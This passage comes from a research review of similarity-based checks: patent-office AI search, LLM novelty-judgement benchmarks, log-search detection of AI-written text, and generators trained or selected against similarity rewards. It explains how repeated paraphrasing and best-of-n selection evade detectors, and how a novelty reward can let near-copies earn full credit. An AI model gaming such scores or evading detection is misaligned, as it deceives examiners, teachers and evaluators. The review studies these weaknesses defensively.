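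The USPTO (2026) extended the pilot to 1 June 2026 to learn more about how well it worked, with a target of at least 3,200 applications. The office does not seem to have published results yet. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) quotes an attorney who found three of the ten documents on one list "at best tangentially relevant" and thought the other seven "missed the mark by miles". One complaint about a single list is weak evidence of the tool's usual performance.

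The European Patent Office's (EPO) search tool, ANSERA, follows concept-based strategies that the examiner sets, according to the EPO's *Cutting-edge tools*. More than 2,500 examiners at over 40 national offices have a version of it, the EPO reports. An automatic pre-search deals with rewording by suggesting alternative terms. In slides from December, the EPO (2025) shows a generated query that groups "edge" with "border", and "means" with "system" and "device". These suggestions should work better for everyday words than for terms an applicant has coined. The EPO's Active Search Division checks every search report before it leaves the office, according to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*.

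The Japan Patent Office's *Action Plan for Utilization of AI technology (Rev.2025)* (2025) includes concept search and automatic re-ranking of patent documents. The office says it also outsources prior-art searches to registered search organisations, so its own software is only part of the check.

The US tools are changing quickly. The law firm Snell & Wilmer reported that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, although supervisors were testing a tool. In March 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (Robertson, 2026) reported that new prior-art search tools would reach examiners within weeks. FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* describes early plans for an image search, which could find an old invention by its drawings regardless of its wording. By October, the acting commissioner for patents was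 promoting AI agents for examiners (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). None of the three offices seems to have published figures on how often its tools miss a relevant document.

### Judging novelty with the right document in hand

Once a search has returned the right document, someone has to compare it with the claim. In a study sponsored by the Japan Patent Office, Ikoma and Mitamura tested whether language models can do this. They used US computing patent applications from 2014 and 2015 that examiners had at first rejected for lack of novelty. A model received a claim and the paragraphs the examiner had cited against it, and had to decide whether the claim was novel. The rejected original claims counted as not novel, and the amended claims that later won a patent as novel.

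The test set came from 398 patents. The table shows each model's best accuracy in any setting, with and without the cited paragraphs. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Judge | Claim only | Claim and cited paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a trained classifier | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| One of the researchers, on 20 examples | 0.65 | 0.60 |

All the models did better when given only the claim, without the earlier document, although nobody can judge novelty from a claim alone. They probably recognised amended claims by their style. Applicants usually overcome a rejection by adding limitations, which makes the claim longer. In the original training data, novel claims averaged 216 words and claims that weren't novel averaged 112. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced the lengths in the training and validation data but apparently not in the test set, so length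 alone could explain much of the models' accuracy when they saw only the claim.

With the cited paragraphs, most errors were claims wrongly judged to be novel. In its best setting, Llama 3 70B recognised 92% of the novel claims but only 33% of those that lacked novelty. When it classified a claim as lacking novelty, it was right 81% of the time. It detected differences readily but often missed equivalences, a pattern that would let a reworded invention through.

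Ikoma and Mitamura also read 20 of the model's explanations. It had judged all twelve novel claims correctly but only two of the eight that lacked novelty. Some of its errors involved features that the earlier text merely implied. One claim required a control unit to create and store parity data, which computers use to detect errors. The cited text described only a transfer of data that implied this step, and the model missed it. In another case the claim had "a latent modification instruction" and the earlier patent had a "speculative instruction prefix". The examiner had treated the prefix as an example of such an instruction, but the model didn't see the connection. (It still gave the right verdict, because the amended claim was novel for other reasons.)

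Llama 3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The results also come from a single field of technology, and the human benchmark is one person's judgement of 20 examples.

### Feature-by-feature tests on European patents

Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, built a more detailed test called FiNE-Patents. When an EPO examiner finds that a claim lacks novelty, the written opinion often cites the passages that disclose each feature of the claim. Knappich and colleagues extracted these citations from the records of 3,163 applications, mainly in computing and telecommunications. The dataset has 3,658 first claims, half of them rejected originals and half amended versions that the EPO later granted. Each claim is paired with the closest earlier patent, which averages about 11,700 words.

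In the test, a system must find the passages that disclose each feature, identify the new features, and decide whether the whole claim is novel. Knappich and colleagues compared simple baselines with several open-weight language models, which examined either the whole claim at once or each feature separately. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and all figures are percentages.

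| System | Finding passages per feature, F1 | Identifying new features, F1 | Novel or not, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.2 | 3.2 | 50.1 |
| Word overlap | 5.7 | 30.9 | – |
| Embeddings | 10.6 | 13.5 | – |
| BERT classifier, claim only | – | – | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, whole claim | 19.2 | 44.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, feature by feature | 20.9 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The passage scores are low partly because they are measured against the examiner's citations, and an examiner doesn't have to cite every passage that discloses a feature. With partial credit for passages that resemble the cited ones, the best model's score rises from 20.9 to 44.1 and the embeddings' score from 10.6 to 32.9.

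Embeddings were better than word overlap at finding passages but worse at identifying new features, catching only 13% of them. The method apparently classed most new features as old because the earlier patent had a passage on the same subject. A higher threshold would have caught more new features but made the method less tolerant of rewording.

The most accurate classifier was not given the earlier patent. It had learned to recognise amended claims, probably from words such as "characterized" and "wherein", even though Knappich and colleagues had balanced the claims for length. They then tested whether the language models used the same shortcuts by selecting 278 claims that the classifier had got wrong. Qwen3.5's accuracy on these was 65.1%, only slightly lower than on the full set, so it was probably comparing the claims with the earlier patent.

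Qwen3.5 still accepted many old inventions as novel. In the whole-claim setup, it called 50.8% of the test claims novel, compared with the 49.5% that were, and its accuracy was 69.1%. These figures imply that it accepted about 32% of the claims that lacked novelty and rejected about 30% of the novel ones. Averaging several attempts raised the accuracy to 70.7%, but it still accepted about a third of the old inventions.

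Better search within the document might not help much. When Knappich and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model the passages the examiner had cited, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 61.5% when it had to find the passages itself. For that model, at least, the difficulty lay in the comparison. With copied research proposals, finding the source seemed to be the bigger problem. FiNE-Patents doesn't test that step because it supplies the right document from the start, whereas a patent office has to find the document and then make the comparison.

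The results also depended heavily on the setup. One small model classified only 3% of claims as novel when it answered without extended reasoning, while a reasoning version of the same size classified 88.5% as novel when it examined the features separately. The examiners' opinions are also imperfect, and Knappich and colleagues did not measure how well human experts perform on the same tasks.

### Rewritten patents and close neighbours

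The claims in both datasets came from ordinary applications and had not been deliberately rewritten by a model. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, had OpenAI's o3 model rephrase patents while keeping the meaning, then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each original and its rewrite were different. They also gave it pairs of similar patents with different patent numbers and asked whether the patents in each pair were the same.

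At first the model did badly on both tasks, judging about 70% of the similar pairs to be the same patent. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning made it much better at recognising rewrites but hardly helped with similar patents. Wu and colleagues explain that o3 had changed the sentence structure of the rewrites but kept the key technical terms, so a model could recognise them from their wording. They suggest that deeper rewriting, which expresses the same concepts in functionally equivalent ways, would be a harder test, but they did not run one.

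The wording of the questions may also have caused the initial errors. The correct answer was "no" in both tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to answer "yes". It usually answered "yes" when asked whether two similar patents were different, but also when asked whether they were the same. Because the answer about a whole document depends so much on phrasing, an office using such a model would need to ask about particular features and check the cited passages.

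In one of the similar pairs, both patents describe a wireless device that receives a broadcast and replies only if it can't decode the message. To distinguish them, a model has to detect that in one patent, the network also tells the device how many times it will repeat the transmission. Wu and colleagues tried three Llama 3.1 models on this pair, including the largest, with 405 billion parameters, and none could tell the patents apart.

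Some pairs may have doubtful labels, however. Wu and colleagues assume that two granted patents always cover distinct inventions, because examiners approved both. But an applicant can get several patents with much the same description and different claims, so a model that classifies two such descriptions as the same is not entirely wrong.

### No test of wording optimised against patent search

There seems to be no published controlled test of a generator instructed or trained to evade prior-art search. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026) comes fairly close, because it has language models amend claims that an examiner has rejected. But it tests whether retrieving examples makes the amendments better grounded, not whether a search would miss the amended claims. It also scores the amendments by both word overlap and embeddings, and the two scores have a rank correlation of only 0.37,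 so a generator trained to lower one would not necessarily lower the other.

*Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) ran a small test of how rewording affects searches of legal passages, using a fixed word list to reword 194 queries. The right passage was among the first ten results in 98% of cases when the stored passages were reworded in the same way, but in only 79% when just the queries were reworded. Patent offices face the second, harder case because older patents keep their original wording. However, the drop may be a different size for patents, and the test did not involve a generator trying to hide anything.

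Studies of novelty judgement show that models often fail to recognise an old invention even when given the right document. Nobody has measured whether a generator optimised against a search tool would make examiners miss more documents. It is reasonable to infer that it would, since the first query comes from the applicant's text and similar methods miss reworded papers and programs, but examiners can also search by classification codes and citations. Similarity Search is also an internal tool, so an outside developer could not train a generator directly on its results. Wording optimised against another search engine might or might not work against it.

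### Limits on the gain from rewording

An invention is harder to disguise than an essay because patent claims must be clear and supported by the description. An applicant who calls a moisture sensor a "hydric state transducer" must still explain what it does, and a search can match the ordinary words in that explanation. The USPTO's search tools use the description and abstract as well as the claims. US examiners also give claims their broadest reasonable interpretation, so renaming an old part doesn't make a claim novel.

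Examiners compare features, so rewording a claim loses most of its effect once an examiner finds the right document. The vineyard patent's wording is nothing like the watering claim's, but an examiner who reads it with the three features in mind will probably see the match, if they have enough time. Nearly 50 patent examiners in focus groups held by the US Government Accountability Office (2025) said they put the number of applications they complete ahead of quality. The USPTO had a backlog of almost 774,000 unexamined applications in the spring of 2026, according to FedScoop.

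US applicants must also disclose relevant earlier documents they know about. This duty discourages deliberate copying, but it does not help when a language model restates an old invention that the applicant does not know about.

A competitor can challenge a patent after it is granted, and a company facing a lawsuit can pay for a much longer search than an examiner has time for. In Europe, others can use the opposition procedure to try to correct the EPO's mistakes. In the United States, challenging a patent at the patent office may have become harder. *USPTO’s Patent Policy Shift*, a report by the software industry group BSA, says the office now refuses most petitions to review granted patents and has proposed further restrictions. BSA is campaigning against this policy, so its account is one-sided. Courts can still declare a patent invalid, but a reworded invention that got past the examiner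 remains protected until someone pays for a successful challenge.

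## Finding AI-written text by searching a log of model outputs

A similarity check can also look for AI-written text by searching a log of a model's outputs. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) that companies offering language models store everything their models write. A teacher could then submit a suspicious essay, and the company would search its log for an output with nearly the same meaning. If the company's model wrote the essay and the log is complete, the source will be in the log, whereas the corpus for an ordinary plagiarism check may not contain it.

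The check works in three steps. Each time the model writes something, the company converts the output into an embedding and adds it to the log. When someone submits a text, the company converts it in the same way and computes its cosine similarity to every stored output. The score is the highest of these similarities:

score = max over i of cos(y′, yᵢ)

Here y′ is the embedding of the submitted text and yᵢ is the embedding of the i-th output in the log. The check reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold T. An unaltered output scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. Krishna and colleagues set T so that the check wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, though they thought even that rate was probably too high for real use.

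They also tried BM25 in place of embeddings. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so they used BM25 only to find the best match in the log, and then scored the word overlap between the two texts from 0 to 1.

### Why a log seemed better than classifiers and watermarks

Classifiers depend on AI-written text being different from human text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any such detector can do:

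AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). With a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of only 0.68.

Krishna and colleagues replied that this limit doesn't apply to a log search, and they seem to be right. The proof assumes a fixed rule for scoring texts, but the log changes with every output. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, its outputs would still be in the log.

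A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds deliberately. In the scheme that both teams tested, the model uses the previous token to split its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then favours green tokens when choosing the next one. A detector that can reproduce the lists counts the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green by chance, a person's 200-token text would have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7, so 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark. If another model reworded a text with 140 green tokens and replaced half of its tokens, the count would fall to at most about 120, barely above the threshold of about 117 that keeps false alarms at 1%.

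*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2023) classes both watermarks and log searches as "prepared" detectors, because the provider has to act before anyone uses the text. Detecting a watermark requires enough of the original tokens to survive, while a log search requires only enough of the meaning.

### Detection rates in 2023

Krishna and colleagues had three language models write 300-token answers to questions, then reworded each answer once with a paraphrasing model they had built to test detectors. The table shows the percentage of AI-written answers that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The figures for reworded answers are for the setting that changed words and order the most. DetectGPT checks whether small changes to a text make it less probable to a language model, as they tend to do with AI-written text.

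| Method | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, reworded | OPT-13B, original | OPT-13B, reworded | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 | 55.8 | 100.0 | 51.4 | – | – |
| DetectGPT | 74.9 | 7.6 | 29.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 21.6 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Log search, embeddings | 100.0 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 85.1 |
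| Log search, BM25 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 96.2 |

These figures are dated, since all three models are obsolete and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. But BM25's advantage over embeddings is consistent with PAN's 2026 results.

The log in this test held only 3,000 outputs. When Krishna and colleagues pooled the answers of all three models, BM25 still found 95.2% of the reworded GPT-2 answers, but embeddings found only 75.4%. Pooling probably raised the threshold, because the human texts used to set it answered the same questions, and each could now resemble any of three AI answers.

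A larger test used two logs of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of books from Project Gutenberg and one in the style of Wikipedia. With BM25, the check detected 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the reworded Wikipedia passages, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With logs of one million outputs, it had detected 98.3% and 90.0%.

Krishna and colleagues describe these drops as slight, but the share of missed Wikipedia passages almost doubled, from 10% to 19.6%. Encyclopedia articles follow common patterns, which may explain why they were harder to tell apart than passages from books. Krishna and colleagues also estimated that a popular chatbot's log would hold almost two billion entries after a year, over 100 times as many as in the test, and a larger log contains more chance matches.

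### Rewriting a text several times

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. They mentioned repeated paraphrasing in a footnote but expected it to distort the meaning too much. Sadasivan and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing on 1,000 passages by a small language model and 1,000 passages from human-written news articles, each about 300 tokens long.

After one round of paraphrasing, the log search still detected almost all the AI-written passages. After five rounds, its accuracy was a little under 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the threshold again allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, 60% accuracy would mean the search found only about a fifth of the AI-written passages. This log contained just 1,000 outputs, so a search of a real provider's log might do worse.

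Sadasivan and colleagues brought detection accuracy close to 50% only by keeping the version of each passage with the lowest detection score. This selection requires access to the scores, which a provider can restrict more easily for a private log than for a classifier that anyone can download.

The watermark's detection rate fell more than the log search's in the first round of paraphrasing. In a similar test with a larger model, the watermark's rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round with the same paraphraser, and to below 20% after five. The log search was therefore clearly better against a single paraphrase, but perhaps little or no better after five.

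Small changes of meaning accumulate because each round starts from the previous version, not from the original. If the second round turns "most patients" into "patients", the third has no way of knowing that "most" was ever there. Suppose each version has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the one before, and the changes are unrelated to each other. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the similarities roughly multiply. After five rounds, the similarity to the original is

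0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With a threshold of 0.8, the check would still catch the text after two rounds (0.81) but not after three (0.73).

Real paraphrases may drift from the original more slowly. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes a newer system that rewrites AI text in the style of human writers. For Reddit posts, the average similarity to the original was 0.93 after one round, 0.90 after two and 0.88 after three. If each round's changes had been unrelated to the others, the similarity would have fallen to about 0.80 after three rounds. Rewritten text that keeps this much of its meaning should be easier to find with a log search, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

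### What the rewriting costs

Sadasivan and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate rewritten versions of 20 passages on a scale from 1 to 5. For the paraphraser they used against the log search, 70% of the ratings after the first round of paraphrasing were 4 or 5, meaning the text had kept all or most of its information. That share fell to 61% after the fifth round, while the share of ratings indicating that most of the information was gone rose from zero to 17.5%. Grammar declined less, from an average rating of 4.28 to 4.07.

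A second paraphraser, based on a chat model, did better. After one round, 92% of its content ratings were 4 or 5, and after five rounds, 80% still were.

Sadasivan and colleagues call the loss of quality slight. That is probably fair for spam, but a student would have to check a rewritten essay carefully if it had a one in six chance of losing most of its content. The researchers also had a language model answer questions using the rewritten passages, and its accuracy fell only from 97% to 95.5%. But each passage came with a single question, so the test would miss damage to anything the question didn't cover. The human study included only 20 passages, so the size of the loss is also uncertain.

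Krishna and colleagues were therefore partly right about distortion. Changes of meaning that hide a text from a log search also make it less useful to the person hiding it, but the studies don't show whether the passages that escaped detection were the ones whose meaning had changed.

### Human writing that matches the log

A log search can also flag text that no model wrote. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to frame a student. The teacher has a language model paraphrase the student's essay, which puts the paraphrase in the log, and the student's original then matches it. In their experiments, the search flagged the original every time. Faking a watermark took much more effort, because they needed a million queries to estimate the green lists (the words the watermark favors) for 181 common words.

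The same thing can happen by accident. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it, the log will contain the polished copy, and the student's own first draft may match it. A watermark would mark the polished version but not the draft. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, raises the problem that Anthropic's watermark also flags text that Claude has only proofread.

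A record of the prompts would be the best evidence that a match was planted. It would help to clear the student by showing that the essay went into the model before the paraphrase came out. But prompts are often more private than outputs. To protect privacy, the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the AI Act, requires any such log to contain only outputs.

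A log search can also misclassify human-written text that a model has recited. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which a log search would classify as AI-written once a model had reproduced it. They suggest that providers also search the model's training data and treat a text found in both the log and the training data as a probable recitation.

### Gaps in the log

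A log covers only one provider. If that provider's model wrote a third of the AI-generated essays at a university, a check that detects 97% of the model's outputs would find only about 32% of those essays. Open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, leave no central log. Watermarks have a similar gap, since someone who runs an open-weight model can usually generate text without one.

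Short texts are also harder to detect. When Krishna and colleagues cut the reworded texts to 20 words and searched a log of two million outputs, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of them. Performance levelled off at around 50 words. Some tasks also leave little room for variation. A person and a model may translate a simple sentence identically, in which case comparing the two texts cannot show who wrote the submitted one.

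Storage and search time are probably smaller obstacles. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that searching them would take 130 seconds on a laptop processor. Usage has changed since then, but a large provider could spread the search over many machines.

Privacy is a harder problem because a model's replies often repeat details from users' questions, so the log would contain medical, legal and personal information. Even a search that returns only yes or no can reveal some of it. For example, an outsider could submit an invented paragraph about a named person's illness, and a match would suggest that the log contained something similar. Krishna and colleagues recommended that providers limit the number of searches, show no stored text and admit only trusted users such as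 teachers.

People in the EU can also ask companies to delete their personal data, which would let someone erase the evidence. Krishna and colleagues argued that detection could justify a temporary exception, and pointed out that OpenAI then kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse. The Code of Practice, however, requires providers that keep logs to let users control what is logged and how long it is kept, and to delete outputs once the log has served its purpose. Someone planning to pass off a model's text as their own could presumably switch off logging first.

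### Watermarks in use, logs still optional

No provider seems to have announced a way for outsiders to check text against its logs. OpenAI has used a comparable approach for video, with internal image and audio searches that could trace videos back to its Sora generator (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). It discontinued Sora in April 2026.

European rules now favour watermarks for text. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, required logging "where necessary", but the final version made it optional. Under the Code, logging may suit text but is not enough by itself. Providers that sign must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. For AI systems already on the market before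 August 2026, the legal duty to mark output began on 2 December.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reported that Anthropic began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for the EU in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, with researchers getting access to the detector first. OpenAI described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Its own tests show that editing can weaken the mark, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, so the main weakness found in 2023 remains.

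A log leaves the text untouched, whereas a watermark influences the choice of words. This advantage may matter little in practice, since Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Watermarks are also easier to check across companies. By February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so nobody has to try each one in turn. Logs would need a similar arrangement, which would expose far more private data.

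Recent research has focused on alternatives to log search. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten text, mentions log search only as a 2023 proposal. It cites an experiment in which trained classifiers lost about 12 to 13 points of accuracy when ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased. Combinations of detectors are also vulnerable. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) found that the combinations that did best on unaltered text were also the ones whose performance dropped the most under paraphrasing.

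*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tests a newer kind of mark, which the provider adds by changing the model's internal activations as it generates text. The mark survived paraphrasing better than a green-list watermark. Detection accuracy fell slightly when the researchers paraphrased the human texts too, because the detector then classified some of them as AI-written.

People outside the AI companies can't easily test how well a log search would work on billions of outputs. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT responses would cost a million dollars, and concluded that only a provider could run the test.

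## Generators trained or selected against a similarity score

If a check catches nine in ten rewritten copies, someone who submits a single rewrite will probably be caught. But someone who can run the check in private and submits only the rewrites that pass will never be caught by it.

It doesn't take many tries. If one rewrite in ten passes and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n rewrites passes is

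1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a check catches 90% of rewrites and each try is independent, the chance that at least one rewrite passes is 65% after ten tries and 90% after 22. If the check catches 99%, it takes 69 tries to reach an even chance and 230 to reach 90%.

Real tries are not fully independent, because some sources are harder to disguise than others. Suppose rewrites of half the sources never pass, while rewrites of the other half pass one time in five. The average pass rate is still one in ten, but ten tries succeed for only 45% of sources, and more tries can never raise that above half. In other cases the result depends heavily on chance, as it did when Moumoula and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the same project.

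Selecting the rewrite with the lowest similarity score can lower the score without making the text any less like its source. If all the rewrites keep the same amount of the original, their scores differ only because of measurement error, and the lowest score is the one that error has reduced the most. For example, if the scores vary randomly around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, about one in ten falls below a threshold of 0.70. The lowest of ten scores averages 0.68, and the lowest of a hundred averages 0.60.

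Developers select in the same way when they generate thousands of ideas and keep those that pass a literature check, or when they try several prompts and keep the one with the best novelty score.

Training goes further because it changes the generator. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Each answer is weighted by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one answer in ten earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful answer gets a weight of +3 and each of the others gets −0.33. A rare success therefore has a large effect, whether it came from a new idea or from an error in the check.

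Classifiers for AI-written text have the same weakness. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that training a rewriting model against such a detector makes its output less likely to be detected.

### A reward for being unlike four papers

The clearest case involving research ideas comes from a team that was trying to improve ideas, not get past a check. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced SGI-Bench, a benchmark of over 1,000 scientific tasks in ten disciplines. In one type of task, a model reads about a research problem and related work, then proposes an idea. Such a task has no answer key, which makes training hard, so the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using distance from existing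 papers as a substitute.

For each idea, an online search supplied four related papers. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the idea's embedding and each paper's, and took the average, S. The novelty reward was

1 if 10 × (1 − S) > 5, and 0 otherwise

so an idea earned the reward when its average similarity was below 0.5. The model could earn another point for using the required format, which it learned within a few steps.

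This reward is coarse: an idea with an average similarity of 0.49 gets the same reward as one with 0.10, while an idea with 0.51 gets none. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the idea would work or even addresses the question. An idea on an unrelated topic would probably be far from all four papers and pass easily.

### The rise from 49.36 to 62.06

After training, the average novelty score of the model's ideas had risen from 49.36 to 62.06. The researchers don't define the score where they report this result. But 49.36 is also the novelty score of the untrained Qwen3-8B in the benchmark's main results, so the measure is almost certainly the same. There it is

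novelty = (dissimilarity + win rate) / 2

Dissimilarity measures how far the idea is from earlier related work. Three language-model judges each vote twice on whether the idea is more novel than an expert-written reference idea, and the win rate is the share of votes the idea wins.

About half of the score is therefore close to what the training rewarded. The score rose by 12.7 points, so its two components must have risen by a total of 25.4 points, but the researchers don't report them separately. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine similarity, on a scale of 100, a fall in average similarity from 0.60 to 0.35 would raise the score by 12.5 points. That would explain nearly the whole gain even if the judges' opinion had not changed.

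The win rate is more independent, because the reward did not include the judges' votes. It is still weak evidence, because model judges tend to overrate novelty, and unfamiliar wording may win their votes as well as lower the cosine similarity. The win rate would have to rise by 25.4 points to produce the whole reported gain, and it probably accounts for only part of it.

By this measure, the trained model matched Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is about thirty times its size and scored 62.05. Before training, the model scored 20.58 out of 100 for feasibility and 26.12 for effectiveness, but the researchers published neither score for the trained model. They warn that optimising for novelty alone risks implausible ideas, and they recommend adding rewards for rigour or feasibility.

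They also compare one pair of answers, on predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining contact maps, which predict which parts of a molecule touch, with the energy functions of Rosetta, an established modelling program. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty. The researchers see this as progress from assembling standard components to more distinctive proposals. The second answer is more specific, but its parts are also familiar techniques. The researchers report no search for earlier uses of the combination, so the comparison doesn't show whether it was new.

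### How a near-copy earns full reward

The average does not show the similarity to the closest paper, which is the most important number. The table shows three invented ideas scored by the SGI-Bench rule.

| Similarity to the four papers | Average | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.4625 | 1 |
| 1.00, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.475 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5125 | 0 |

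The first idea nearly duplicates one paper, and the second has the same embedding as one. Both earn the full reward, while the third, which is only moderately similar to anything, earns nothing.

Retrieving more papers makes this worse. If an idea has a similarity of 1 to one of n papers, it still passes when the others average less than

(n/2 − 1) / (n − 1)

A wider search dilutes the copied paper's score more. With four papers, the others must average below 0.33, but with ten they only have to average below 0.44.

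Whether a model could exploit this loophole depends on the embedding model, which the researchers don't name where they describe the reward. Some embedding models rarely give two texts on related subjects a similarity score as low as 0.3. With such an embedding model, three dissimilar papers would be unlikely to appear alongside the copied one, and few ideas, copied or not, would pass at a threshold of 0.5. The reward rose during training, so some ideas passed.

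A copied idea can also pass because its source is not among the four papers. In Liu and Zhai's benchmark, the paper a reviewer had named usually ranked below fourth.

These examples show only what the reward permits. The study contains no evidence that Qwen3-8B copied anything, and its training may have led it to produce ideas that really were new.

### Distance as a novelty score in 2026

Newer work still scores novelty by distance, though not always by a plain average. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, score research ideas from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Seventy per cent of the novelty score depends on similarity to papers retrieved from Semantic Scholar, and the rest is a language model's estimate. To calculate the similarity part, they give the closest paper a weight of 0.6 and the average of all retrieved papers a weight of 0.4:

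s = 0.6 × closest + 0.4 × average

They then convert s to a score that falls from 5 towards 0 as s rises and equals 2.5 when s is 0.72. The next table applies their formula to invented ideas, each compared with four papers, and shows what would happen if only the average or only the closest paper counted.

| Similarity to the four papers | Average only | Closest only | LigBench's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
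| Near-copy, other papers distant (0.95, then 0.30 three times) | 4.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Near-copy, other papers close (0.95, then 0.65 three times) | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary idea (0.70 four times) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The mix is clearly safer than the average, but the first near-copy still scores fairly well. If the language model gave it a 4 for novelty, its final score would be 2.59, close to the 2.58 average for ideas from GPT-5.2 in LigBench's results. In a test on 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, accepted papers averaged 2.63 and rejected ones 2.23. The second near-copy would get 1.75 with the same novelty score of 4. It is probably the more realistic example, since the average similarity in LigBench's dataset is 0.68.

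Wang and colleagues chose the weights by comparing the scores with human judgements of novelty. The correlation with those judgements was 0.61 using the average alone, 0.62 using the closest paper alone and 0.72 using the mix. People apparently consider both whether an idea has a close predecessor and how crowded its field is. The weights that best fit human ratings may not be the safest for training, because ordinary ideas include few near-copies and a generator trained against the score might produce many more. Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that LigBench could serve as a reliable reward for training idea generators.

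*MindFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses distance from existing literature to evaluate ideas but does not train directly on it. The system learns which sequence of steps, such as criticising an idea or looking for analogies, suits each topic. Its training signal comes from language-model judges that rank competing ideas.

Six experts also ranked ideas from MindFlow and three other systems on 50 topics, without knowing which system produced them. AI-Researcher is a 2024 pipeline by Si and colleagues, and VIRSCI uses several cooperating agents. All figures range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more novelty.

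| System | Distance from literature | Expert rating, problem | Expert rating, method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0.352 | 0.175 | 0.100 |
| AI-Researcher | 0.474 | 0.600 | 0.325 |
| VIRSCI | 0.457 | 0.650 | 0.613 |
| MindFlow | 0.541 | 0.688 | 0.550 |

The AI Scientist's ideas were the least novel by both the distance score and the experts' judgment, and MindFlow did well on both. But AI-Researcher did slightly better than VIRSCI on the distance score, while the experts thought VIRSCI's methods were much more novel. With only four systems, these results give modest support for distance as a measure of novelty in systems that were not trained on it.

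### A generator that exploited its judge

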